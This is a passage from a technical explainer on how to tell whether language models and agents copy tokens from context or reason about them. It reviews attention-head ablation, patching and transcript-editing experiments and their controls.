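In the counting task, the answer depends entirely on the text. Copying can also compete with something the model learned in training. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested this with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can either copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from training.

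GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, ranked the false word above the true one in 96 percent of 10,000 prompts, and Pythia-6.9B did so in about 70 percent. This may not be an error, because each prompt begins with an instruction to redefine something.

Ortu and colleagues calculated how much more each head added to the logit of the false word than to the logit of the true one. A few heads in the later layers of GPT-2 strongly favoured the false word. Two others accounted for about 70 percent of the total effect in the opposite direction. These two attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its logit, rather than attending to "iPhone" and retrieving "Apple". One of them is the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues had explained.

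The researchers then strengthened this effect. In the two heads, they multiplied the attention from the last position to the false word by a factor $\alpha$,

$$a_{ij} \leftarrow \alpha\, a_{ij},$$

leaving all other attention weights as they were. With $\alpha = 5$, the share of true answers in GPT-2 rose from 4 to about 50 percent. The same change to three heads in Pythia raised it from 30 to about 50 percent. Ortu and colleagues described this as strengthening factual recall, even though the heads worked by pushing the false word down.

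### Do these heads favour facts?

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* that the result has two possible explanations. The heads might suppress words that conflict with facts the model has learned, or they might suppress anything the model is about to copy. The two can be distinguished with a prompt whose context is true, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Boosting the heads should make "Apple" less likely if they suppress all copying, but not if they suppress only words that conflict with learned facts.

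The second prediction was right. With true statements in the prompt, GPT-2's share of correct answers fell below 90 percent at $\alpha = 5$ and below 70 percent at $\alpha = 10$. Pythia's also fell below 70 percent at $\alpha = 10$, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". Boosting random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 by similar factors had left most answers to the original prompts unchanged, so the heads under study do have a special role, which appears to be general copy suppression. When "Google" is suppressed, "Apple" is often the next most likely word, so the answer becomes true as a by-product.

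Some of the apparent recall may have been copying. In 62.3 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contained the true answer, as "Nintendo DS Lite" contains the name of its maker. At $\alpha = 10$, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71 percent of these prompts but to 23 percent of the others. For 45 percent of the others, it gave neither the true nor the false word. When the subject did not contain the answer, Pythia's share of true answers rose from about 30 to 40 percent, so Pythia, the larger model, seems to have recalled more.

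*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), another re-examination from the same year, found that rewording the prompt could increase GPT-2's true answers as much as changing the heads. The researchers first corrected the data, because GPT-2 had learned the true answer to only 5,179 of the 10,000 original prompts. On the corrected set, it gave the true answer 5 percent of the time, or 46 percent with the two heads boosted. The researchers then kept the false statement but replaced the repeated sentence with a question, "What company developed iPhone?" On a separate set of such prompts, GPT-2 gave the true answer 49.8 percent of the time without any intervention.

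The question asks for the same information as the unfinished sentence, so a model that processed only the meaning should respond to both in much the same way. GPT-2's strong preference for the false word therefore depended largely on the repeated wording, which gives an induction head a close match. Replacing "Redefine" with "Fact Check" did not raise the share of true answers, which fell slightly to 3.4 percent.

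The intervention worked less well in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head in this model that strongly favoured the false word. Turning it off, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the true word, raised the share of true answers only from 15 to 22 percent. The competition may involve more heads in this model, or reading logits from single heads may have missed the important ones.

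### When a tool returns a wrong value

An agent faces a similar conflict when a tool result contradicts what its model learned in training. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 542 factual questions. Each model first answered from memory, then answered again with a tool result that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. The main results come from instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

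When a model had been right and the tool was wrong, the model kept its correct answer in only 6.5 to 17.1 percent of cases. It adopted the tool's answer in 86.0 to 93.1 percent of cases when it had been wrong and the tool was right, and in about 80 percent when both were wrong. None of 120 sampled responses to wrong tool results mentioned the disagreement.

These figures describe behaviour and don't show that copy heads caused it. A model may repeat a tool's value because it treats tools as usually more reliable than its memory, which is often sensible. Presentation also affected two of the models. When the same wrong value came in a retrieved passage instead of a tool result, Qwen repeated it 35 percentage points less often and Llama 11 points less often. Token copying alone doesn't easily explain this difference, since the value was available to copy either way.

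*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2026) reports that models sometimes rely on their own memory over the tool. Its comparison of models' answers from memory with their answers using tools also shows why always relying on one source is risky. For GPT-4o, the two answers conflicted on 14.1 percent of questions, and the tool-based answer was right more than twice as often as the remembered one. For QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model, the remembered answer was right about six times as often, perhaps because the model used its tools badly.

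Boosting copy-suppression heads would be a poor remedy for wrong tool results, because these heads would also oppose correct values. Some of the training that Varlamov and colleagues tried had this drawback in Mistral, which kept its correct answers 41.8 percentage points more often but followed correct tools 27.6 points less often. The same training improved Gemma on both measures, by 17.0 and 5.6 points, so a model can learn to be more selective about which tool results it follows.

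A tool that returns a plausible wrong value is also more dangerous than one that returns an error. After an error message, the four models declined to answer in 73.9 to 99.5 percent of cases, though the rate varied by error type. A tool that can't confirm a price is therefore safer returning an error than an old figure. If it returns the old figure, an agent may copy it exactly, add it correctly to another price and still report the wrong total.

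An agent can't check most of the values it handles against the model's stored knowledge. That knowledge may include who developed the iPhone, but it doesn't include Harlow's ticket number or today's price for a valve. To catch a mistake in a value that isn't stored, the agent needs another source, such as a second search or a conflicting detail elsewhere in the transcript.

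## Which interventions on heads show that a model is copying?

Suppose a tool returns ticket 48213, the agent writes `escalate(ticket=48213)`, and one of the model's heads attends to the number in the tool result as the model writes it. To show that this head copied the number, researchers need evidence that its output raised the number's logit, that the model's output depended on this contribution, and that the output would have changed to match a different number in the same place. No single measurement shows all three. An attention map shows only where a head attends. The most demanding experiments change only the information that a head takes from earlier tokens.

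### Attention maps and copying scores

To make an attention map, researchers run the model normally and record how much weight a head gives to each earlier position. The map shows which positions could have contributed to the head's output. The most common mistake is to treat a large weight as proof that the model used the token. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) cites Jain and Wallace's finding that attention weights often don't correlate with how much a word matters to the output.

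A copying score also takes the head's output into account, but a high score shows only that the head can copy, not that the model depends on it. A high prefix-matching score doesn't show dependence either. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) found a head with a prefix-matching score of at least 0.869 in each of eight small open models. Removing the top-scoring head significantly worsened performance on a copying task in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but the effect was weak or non-significant in the GPT-2 models.

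### Zero and mean ablation

Ablation tests whether a model needs a head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits Michel and colleagues with introducing zero ablation of heads in 2019. They set the outputs of the 144 heads in BERT, an older language model, to zero one at a time and found that most contributed little. If zeroing a head's output makes 48213 much less likely, the model needed something in that output to write the number.

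That something may not be the number. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output on a prompt $x$ into two parts, which in simplified notation are

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x).$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, and $\delta(x)$ is the part that varies with the prompt. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. The identity of a copied ticket number has to be in $\delta(x)$, because $\mu$ is the same for every prompt. But later layers may also rely on $\mu$, so zero ablation can disrupt predictions unrelated to copying. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, so there is no reason to expect it to be neutral.

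Mean ablation is therefore better suited to testing for copying, but the result depends on which prompts are averaged. If every reference prompt contains 48213, the average output will contain it, and the ablation won't remove the copying. Resample ablation, which uses the head's output from one other prompt, can introduce a competing number from that prompt.

The choice between zero and mean ablation doesn't always make much difference. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads that were important for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's performance on those problems by 40.6 percent with zero ablation and 36.3 percent with mean ablation.

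"Ablation" can also mean changing a head's attention. In list-recall experiments, Bajaj and colleagues set the attention scores of the chosen heads either to minus infinity or to their mean. With the mean, a head still passes on information from the text, but no longer from the positions it would have picked out.

Ablation code can easily remove the wrong thing. GPT-2 joins the outputs of the 12 heads in a layer and then multiplies them by an output matrix, which mixes them. If researchers zero one head's share of the numbers after this step, they remove a little of every head's output without fully removing any head. Huang found this error in existing code and tested its effects in GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "lamp river stone glass. lamp river stone", where the next word should be "glass". The effects of the faulty and correct ablations were almost uncorrelated across the 144 heads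 (correlation 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

Even the correct ablation didn't isolate copying. Three of the five heads on its list were in the first layer, where induction heads can't form. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right answer by an average of 0.41 nats on new copying prompts, but also by about 0.27 nats on simple sums. The difference between the two effects was not reliably larger than for random heads ($p = 0.078$, and $p = 0.274$ in a larger repeat). The heads do matter for the copying task, but possibly only because they matter for almost any text.

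### Attention knockout

Attention knockout is more selective than ablation because it blocks only a head's attention to chosen tokens and leaves the rest of the head working. If the agent stops writing 48213 when a head can't attend to the number in the tool result, the model needed that connection. The result doesn't show whether the head passed on the number itself or something else, such as the information that the ticket is still open.

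Researchers often overlook that blocking attention to one position increases the weights on the others, because the weights must still sum to one. If a head gives three positions weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, blocking the first raises the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. A head that can no longer attend to 48213 might therefore copy 59107 more strongly. This could be why Crosbie and Shutova often did more damage to InternLM2-20B by blocking the induction pattern than by removing the heads altogether.

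Knockout can also miss a real dependence. If an earlier layer has moved the number to another position, the head may still be able to read it there.

### Activation patching and random noise

If researchers patch in a vector from a run in which the tool returned 59107, and the patched model writes 59107, the vector carried information that determined the number. A change in the output is not enough to show this, because the patch also erases the original vector, and that loss could have caused the change.

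Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, separated these two effects with a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Early in training, however, Pythia models prefer the repeated name. After 2,000 training steps, Pythia-160M gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one in only 31.7 percent of prompts. The logit difference,

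$$\text{LD} = z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{repeated}},$$

was −0.753 on average.

The researchers replaced the residual-stream vectors at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5 with vectors from a matched prompt that had a different name there, such as "Alice". This raised the logit difference by 0.953, to +0.200. Inserting random vectors of the same length instead raised it by 0.920, so nearly all of the improvement came from destroying what the model had stored at that position rather than from supplying a different name. In the fully trained model, the two replacements lowered the logit difference by 4.123 and 4.126.

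Random vectors had large effects at other positions too. In the early model, they raised the logit difference by 2.152 at the first "John" and lowered it by 3.536 at "Mary" and by 0.815 at the word after the first "John". A large effect from patching a whole position shows that the model stores something important there, but not what it is. To show a transfer, researchers have to check that the output moves towards the content of the inserted vector, not just away from the original answer.

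Finding information in a vector doesn't show that the information causes the output either. Dahiya and Blondin identified a direction in the vectors at the second "John" that indicated whether the name had occurred before. When they subtracted this direction, the share of prompts in which the model preferred the correct name fell from 31.7 to 29.0 percent, and to 23.0 percent when they subtracted four times as much. The share should have risen if the direction had caused the preference for the repeated name. Subtracting random directions had hardly any effect.

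### Swapping only the values read at the source

The researchers first chose which heads to test for copying the repeated name. They replaced each head's output in turn on one set of prompts. They kept a head if replacing its output made the correct name more likely and improved that name's lead over both the repeated name and an unrelated third name. They then ranked these heads on a second set of prompts and fixed the selection, which in Pythia-160M contained 21 of the 144 heads.

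They then replaced the outputs of all these heads at once. Taking the replacements from a single prompt would have introduced the name in that prompt, and the correct name might have gained only because this new rival competed with the repeated one. They used a control mean instead. For each head, they averaged its output at the final position over many prompts $x_k$ in which no name repeats,

$$h(x) \leftarrow \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} h(x_k).$$

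The average covers many pairs of names in both orders, so it doesn't represent any particular rival name. The prompts used to compute the average shared no names or sentence templates with those in the final test.

This replacement raised the logit difference by 0.804 in Pythia-160M, so the heads had been pushing the model towards the wrong name. But they could have done this without copying, for example by responding to the repetition itself.

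The next experiment tested whether the selected heads carried the name. The researchers took a prompt in which "John" occurs twice and a second prompt with "Mary" in place of the first "John". In the first prompt, they replaced only the value vectors that these heads read at that position with those from the second prompt. They left the queries and keys alone, so the swap changed the name that the heads read without directly changing where they attended. The text of the first prompt stayed the same, including the second "John".

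If the heads merely responded to repetition, they should have continued to favour "John". Instead, the logit of "John" fell by 2.025 and the logit of "Mary" rose by 2.257. The researchers also measured how far the correct name was ahead of its closest rival,

$$\text{margin} = z_{\text{correct}} - \max(z_{\text{repeated}},\, z_{\text{third}}),$$

where the third name doesn't appear in the prompt. The margin rose by 0.972. It rose less than the gap between the two names, presumably because the third name became the closest rival once the repeated name had fallen.

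The researchers tested four models, each at the point in training where it most strongly favored the repeated name, and the results were in the same direction in all four. They trained the fourth, a 160-million-parameter model, separately. The last three columns of the table give the effects of the value swap.

| Model | Heads replaced | Control mean, change in LD | Repeated name's logit | Substituted name's logit | Margin |
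|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 21 | +0.804 | −2.025 | +2.257 | +0.972 |
| Pythia-410M | 17 | +0.285 | −0.732 | +0.754 | +0.596 |
| Pythia-1B | 22 | +0.381 | −0.364 | +0.417 | +0.212 |
| Separately trained 160M | 12 | +0.180 | −0.478 | +0.550 | +0.412 |

The change in the output matches the change at the source, which is strong evidence of copying. Random noise at the same position could lower the logit of "John", but we wouldn't expect it to raise the logit of "Mary" in particular.

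The evidence applies to the selected heads as a group, and individual heads may have different roles. It also applies only to the model's preference between names, because Pythia-160M wrote neither name on 98.67 percent of prompts at this stage of training.

The swap also doesn't show whether a head copies a token or its meaning. A value vector at "John" could carry the word or the person, and the output would match the swapped-in value in both cases. This hardly matters for a ticket number. To test a word like "overdue", researchers could insert the values from a prompt that uses "late" instead. If the model then wrote "late", the heads would probably be carrying the word. If it still wrote "overdue", they might be carrying only the meaning, though other heads could be supplying the original word.

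The same method could work on an agent transcript. Researchers would replace the values at 48213 with those from a run in which the tool returned 59107, then check whether the next call contains 59107. If the number takes several tokens, they would have to swap the values at each of them.

### High induction scores in heads a model doesn't need

A head can copy well without being important to the model. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to strengthen induction heads by adding short sequences of random tokens, each followed by its copy, to a model's training text. They compared these models with ones trained on only natural text with the same amount of computation. In the smaller models (0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters), the copied sequences led to induction heads in earlier layers. But few-shot accuracy didn't consistently improve.

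The researchers then removed the 2 percent of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores. Accuracy on a set of simple few-shot tasks fell by 22.6 percent in the 0.13-billion-parameter model trained on natural text, but by only 4.9 percent in the model trained with copied sequences. Sabry and Belz suggest that the extra training spread the copying over more heads, so the model depended less on any one of them.

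These figures need some caution. The smallest model has 12 heads per layer, so removing 2 percent presumably meant removing one head from every layer. Only three of the heads selected in the natural-text model had a positive induction score. Removing the same number of random heads from that model raised its accuracy by 17.0 percent, which suggests a lot of noise. At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model formed clear induction heads first and was hurt more by losing them, so at that size the model with the higher induction scores also depended more on those heads.

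The number of induction heads is also a poor measure of how well a model copies. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a separate module to transformers that points to an earlier token and copies it. The model's prediction is

$$p(w) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(w) + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(w),$$

where $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary prediction, $p_{\text{copy}}$ is the module's distribution over tokens in the context, and $\lambda$ is the weight that the model gives to the module at that step.

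Godey and Artzi tested models with 1.7 billion parameters on random sequences followed by a copy, and the models with the module copied better than ordinary models. Yet on sequences of 128 tokens, the models with the module had only 4 heads with an induction score above 0.3, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. The module apparently did much of the copying that these heads do in ordinary models. Ordinary models have no such module, so the result doesn't mean that an ordinary model with few induction heads copies well.

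Other parts of an ordinary transformer can matter as much to copying as the heads. In Pythia-70M, Saldaña Ulloa found that removing the top induction head lowered a score for copying from context by 1.41, while removing the feed-forward network in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. The feed-forward network can't fetch a token from an earlier position, but it may process what the heads fetch, or removing it may damage the model more generally. A study that removes only heads can't show that they matter more than the other components.

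### Compensation after an ablation

Ablation can also make an important head look unimportant. In the fully trained GPT-2 small, three "name-mover" heads help copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence about Mary and John. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changed the correct name's lead, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads that contribute little in the intact model had taken over. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

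Weaker copy suppression explains part of the compensation in this task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al.) attributes 39 percent of the compensation to two suppression heads. The backup heads instead attend more to the name and copy it.

Compensation also occurs outside this task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it over a million tokens of ordinary text and reports it for many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B, though it is rarely complete. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of 48213, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 1.2. Other components have made up the remaining 0.8, so the ablation understates the head's contribution in the intact model.

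To find backup heads, Gong, Lu and colleagues measure the effect of removing each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads. If $E(u)$ is the size of the change in the output when they remove head $u$, and $S$ is the set of main heads, the score is

$$\text{growth}(u) = E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - E(u \mid S \text{ intact}).$$

A backup head scores high because it matters mainly after the others are removed. A head that matters equally with or without them scores zero. On the name task, this score separated the eight known backup heads from the rest with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

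The result depended on which heads were removed first. When the test was repeated with 16 other sets of three heads whose removal changed the output by a similar amount, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The backup heads were therefore responding to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

Researchers must already know at least some of the main heads to use this method. If an agent's next call still contains 48213 after they remove a suspected copy head, they could use the method to look for other heads that now do the copying before concluding that the first one did nothing.

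### How much does the simple induction account explain?

Causal scrubbing tests a complete explanation of how a model produces its output, while the methods so far test single components or groups of them. Researchers specify which information each component is supposed to use and replace everything else with values from an unrelated text. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

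In a two-layer transformer without feed-forward networks, researchers applied causal scrubbing to the simple account of induction heads, in which the query encodes only the current token, the key only the token before each earlier position, and the value only the token to be copied. The test used text positions where induction is likely to help. The model's loss there was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text. The difference of 0.053 is what the heads contribute. The share of it that an explanation accounts for is

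$$\text{share} = \frac{0.213 - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{0.213 - 0.160}.$$

The model kept 90 percent of the heads' contribution when only the values were restricted to what the account allows, 79 percent when only the keys were restricted, and 51 percent when only the queries were restricted. Restricting all three together left 35 percent, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

The researchers then let the queries and keys use the last three tokens and included the effect of first-layer heads that attend to other copies of the current token. This more detailed account explained 86 percent. The simple account was therefore fairly accurate about what the heads copy, but it left out much of the information that determines where they copy from.

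### Controls for an ablation experiment

The random heads in a comparison should match the suspected copy heads in number and layer, because removing a head may do more damage in some layers than in others. Huang compared the five selected heads in GPT-2 small with 1,000 random sets of five. Removing a head had an average effect of 0.412 nats for the selected heads, 0.029 for random heads from anywhere in the model, and 0.051 for random heads from matching layers.

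A few random sets aren't enough. If $k$ of $B$ random sets have at least as large an effect as the selected heads, the usual estimate of the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

With the 24 random heads that Saldaña Ulloa used, $p$ can't fall below 1/25, or 0.04, however large the effect is. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), a study of a model that processes images and text, used 20 random sets for most comparisons but 250 for two, which lowers the smallest possible $p$ from about 0.048 to 0.004. On one measure, the effects of individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so comparison with a single random set could have made the selected heads look special or ordinary, depending on the set.

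Heads from the same layer may still differ in obvious ways, such as how strongly they attend to names. Dahiya and Blondin therefore built 200 control sets matched to their copying heads on six properties, including attention to each name and the size of the head's output. In Pythia-160M, replacing the selected heads raised the logit difference by 1.092 on these test prompts, while replacing a control set raised it by at most 0.056. In the separately trained model, the increases were 0.319 for the selected heads and at most 0.316 for the controls, so the evidence for special copying heads is much weaker there.

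Researchers should also measure the effect on prompts that they didn't use to choose the heads. The highest-scoring heads in any sample score high partly by chance, so measuring their effect on that same sample will overstate it on average. Changing only the names doesn't fully prevent this if the new prompts follow the same sentence pattern, so Dahiya and Blondin also used different templates for choosing heads and measuring their effect.

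Accuracy can hide large effects. Replacing one important head in the fully trained Pythia-1B halved the logit difference, from 3.226 to 1.634, but the correct name still scored higher in 99.3 percent of prompts. Log-probabilities or logit differences would reveal the change. Accuracy also can't show further harm when a model fails a task from the start, as GPT-2 small did when it got none of Huang's sums right.

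The last control tests general ability. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the five maths heads lowered general performance by only 1.0 percent, which makes broad damage an unlikely explanation for the 40.6 percent fall on maths problems. Removing five random heads lowered maths performance by 6.0 percent. For an agent, this control should include tasks that it can normally do without copying from the transcript. It should also check that the agent still writes valid tool calls, because an agent that can't will stop passing on the ticket number even if its copy heads are intact.

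## How can a test on an agent transcript tell copying from reasoning?

Ablating a copy head can show that an agent needs the head, but the agent may still reason about whatever the head copies. Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and edit the transcript so that copying and reasoning lead to different outputs, then check which output the agent produces.

Suppose an agent is working through support tickets with the instruction "Today is 14 March. Escalate overdue tickets." It has just escalated ticket 30177, and a search now returns `ticket_id 48213, due 9 March`. The agent writes `escalate(ticket_id=48213)`. It may have compared the dates, or it may have repeated its last call with the new number. Five edits to the transcript can help show which it did.

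| Edit | If the agent copies | If the agent reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Change the due date to 20 March | It escalates the ticket, like the last one | It leaves the ticket alone |
| Add a later result that extends the deadline by two weeks | It escalates the ticket | It leaves the ticket alone |
| Change `ticket_id` to "case number" in the search result | It often writes the wrong number, such as 30177 | It still writes 48213 |
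| Replace `escalate` with a made-up name, defined once | It repeats the new name just as easily | It has to use the definition, so it may make more mistakes |
| Ask how many days late the ticket is | It gives a number from the transcript, such as 9 or 14 | It answers 5 |

Changing the ticket number to 59107 would show whether the agent takes the number from the search result, but it wouldn't distinguish copying from reasoning, because both would produce 59107. Changing the due date is more useful because the date determines what the agent should do. For the last edit, 6 March would be a poor choice of due date. The right answer would be 8, which is also a digit in 48213, so a model that reads numbers digit by digit could copy it from there.

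The third and fourth edits test narrower claims. Renaming the field blocks exact prefix matching, but a head that matches more loosely could still connect "case number" with `ticket_id`. Made-up names hinder reasoning more than copying, which is why Feucht and colleagues used lists of nonsense to isolate token copying.

### Outdated and wrong results

An agent that gives a wrong answer based on an outdated result may have reasoned correctly rather than copied. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) describes a coding agent that read in a file that orders of 100 or more qualified for free shipping. The threshold in the file then changed to 50 without the agent seeing it, and the agent said that an order of 60 didn't qualify. Its transcript contained only the old threshold, so an agent that compared the numbers correctly would have given the same answer. Changing the file can distinguish copying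 from reasoning only if the new threshold is also in the transcript.

*The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) met this condition. It studied sub-agents, which take over part of a task from another agent and often inherit its transcript. Each sub-agent received enough evidence to work out the answer, for example by adding up the items in several categories. In one version, the sub-agent also inherited a correct conclusion and up to 32 copies of an outdated one.

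With 32 copies, Qwen3-1.7B was 19 percentage points less accurate than with the evidence alone, while Qwen3-8B was 13 points more accurate. In at least 94 percent of their errors, the models chose the outdated conclusion. Models merely confused by a long transcript would have chosen the other wrong options more often.

Controls on Qwen3-1.7B support this reading. Compared with giving the model the evidence alone, adding irrelevant filler of the same length as the outdated copies raised accuracy by 33 points. Adding exact copies of the outdated conclusion lowered it by 15 points, and adding reworded copies lowered it by 11. The interval for the reworded copies ran from a loss of 24 points to a gain of 3, so it's unclear whether the exact wording mattered.

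The larger model may have copied the answer instead of recomputing it, because the correct conclusion was also in its transcript. When Hu and Ramachandran removed that conclusion, Qwen3-8B chose the outdated one 94 percent of the time, although it still had all the evidence. It had apparently been comparing the two conclusions and picking the better one. A stricter test would add new evidence that implies the answer without stating it, as the two-week extension does in the ticket example.

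A model can also continue from its own last answer instead of a correction. Serval made Qwen3-8B lose count of its records by inserting irrelevant text before each one, then gave it the true count once. In 5 of 15 runs, the model kept counting from its own wrong number. In four others, it returned to the true count for at least five steps and later lost it again, but the irrelevant text continued throughout and could have caused the later errors.

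In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) kept an agent's instructions and tools the same and changed only what the tools returned. One task was HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. The table gives scores out of 100 for overlap with the right answer.

| Model | No evidence returned | Correct results | Misleading passages |
|---|---|---|---|
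| GPT-4o | 52.7 | 65.8 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3 | 44.8 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9 | 39.1 | 0.1 |

The condition without evidence shows what each model can answer from memory. GPT-4o lost nearly all of this ability when it received misleading passages. Qwen2.5-7B solved 52 percent of a set of maths problems without a calculator, but 14 percent with a faulty one. These scores measure only whether the answers are right, so they can't show whether an agent copied from a misleading result or reasoned from it. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to count how many wrong answers contain the inserted value and how many follow from it by a further step.

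The same check is necessary when the right answer appears nowhere in the transcript. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that models were much more accurate at looking up values or adding them separately than at doing both together, so a wrong total may be a failed calculation. Wrong totals point to copying only if they match numbers already in the transcript more often than chance would explain.

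### Renamed fields and arbitrary labels

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a tool changes between two tasks. In one case, an agent scheduled a meeting and listed the participants in a field called `attendees`. The calendar service then renamed the field `guests`, and the agent received an updated tool definition. An agent that reads the definition would write `guests` in its next call, while one that copies its earlier call would write `attendees`. The service accepted the old name without an error but stored the meeting without participants.

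The researchers made several changes of this kind and tested six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3. Agents that had used the old version succeeded in 49 percent of tasks even when the tool definition showed the change. When only the documentation described it, success fell as low as 26 percent. Agents without the earlier task succeeded in 88 to 100 percent of tasks. Agents whose earlier task used the current version always succeeded, so an earlier call in the transcript did no harm in itself.

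The agents reused the format of their old calls without copying them whole. In tests where the second task depended on information from the first, the first call that changed anything had the right content, such as the right participants, in at least 95 percent of runs. Either token copying or a belief that the tool still worked the same way could explain the reused format. One agent noticed that a field was missing from the new definition but kept it anyway, writing, "The tool accepted duration\_minutes before. I'll do the same."

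Another change kept the field name and reversed the meaning of its values, so that 4 became the highest priority instead of 1. When the documentation didn't explain the values, the agents always used the old meaning at first. This isn't necessarily copying either, because an agent could correctly apply the old rule to a new request.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of arbitrary labels, although it involves a question about code rather than an agent. Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function with two parameters called `max` and `min`. The function multiplies a random number by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so when `max` is 10 and `min` is 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`. The original names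 had suggested a different range from the one the function produces.

Arbitrary labels can therefore help reasoning as well as hinder it. Here the error came from the meaning of the names, so a test that treated all semantic processing as good reasoning would have missed it. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that small changes in wording can alter an output for no apparent reason. Researchers should compare the effect of a meaningful edit with that of an irrelevant one, such as changing the name of a customer who plays no part in the task.

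### Combining an edit with an ablation

Editing the transcript shows what the output depends on, and ablating heads shows which ones the model needs. Together, these methods can test whether particular heads matter mainly when the model can copy by exact match. The following numbers are invented.

Researchers give an agent 200 transcripts in which a search result and the next call both use the name `ticket_id`, and another 200 in which the result says "case number" instead. In both versions, the agent has to pass on the right ticket number. The researchers run each version with the model intact, with its copy heads ablated, and with an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers ablated. They use separate transcripts to choose the copy heads.

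| Field names | Intact model | Copy heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 96% | 31% | 93% |
| Reworded | 90% | 84% | 88% |

Ablating the copy heads lowers accuracy by 65 points with matching names and by 6 points with reworded ones. The difference between the two drops is

$$D = (0.96 - 0.31) - (0.90 - 0.84) = 0.59,$$

or 59 points. If all the runs are independent, with $n = 200$ in each cell, the standard error is

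$$\sqrt{\frac{0.96 \cdot 0.04 + 0.31 \cdot 0.69 + 0.90 \cdot 0.10 + 0.84 \cdot 0.16}{200}} \approx 0.049.$$

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent interval of about 10 points either way, from 49 to 69.

Removing random heads lowers accuracy by 3 points with matching names and 2 points with reworded ones, a difference of only 1 point. The 59-point difference from removing the copy heads is therefore hard to explain as general damage. If removing random heads had instead lowered accuracy by 36 and 5 points, general damage could have accounted for 31 of those 59 points.

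Three results would count against the claim that the agent uses these heads to copy by exact match. First, accuracy with matching names might stay near 96 percent after the ablation, although backup heads could also cause this. Second, accuracy might fall about equally in both versions, which would mean that the heads matter whatever the field is called in the result. Third, the ablated agent might mostly write broken tool calls, whereas the claim predicts valid calls with the wrong ticket number.

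The result in the table wouldn't show that the agent reasons when the names differ, because it has to copy 48213 in both versions. The test distinguishes finding the number by exact match from finding it some other way. To test reasoning, researchers would also have to change the due date and see whether the ablated agent still makes the right decision.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) reports an experiment with a similar logic. It compares questions that a model can answer by repeating words from a long text with questions that depend on what a passage means. The researchers chose heads by how much more they raised the logit of the right answer when attending to the relevant passage than when attending to the rest of the text.

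In Qwen3-8B, ablating 50 of these heads lowered the score on the meaning-based questions from 0.401 to zero. Ablating 50 heads chosen by the older copy-paste score lowered it to 0.292, and ablating random heads never lowered it below 0.358. This fits the reworded row of the invented table, where removing copy heads does little damage. However, the heads that Gema and colleagues selected weren't specific to meaning, since removing them also harmed literal retrieval, though less, in five of the six models they tested.

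Ablating any heads that raise the right answer's logit might lower the score, whether or not they retrieve anything, and ablating random heads can't rule this out. The researchers therefore also ablated heads that contributed to the answer mainly from other parts of the text. This had little effect, so the original drop in score depended on where the heads got their information.

### When runs aren't independent

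The interval of 10 points assumes 200 unrelated transcripts in each cell. Agent benchmarks often have fewer tasks and run each one several times. If one task has an unusually clear search result, all its runs are likely to succeed, so ten runs of that task tell researchers less than single runs of ten tasks. With $m$ runs per task and a correlation of $\rho$ between runs of the same task, the variance grows by a factor of

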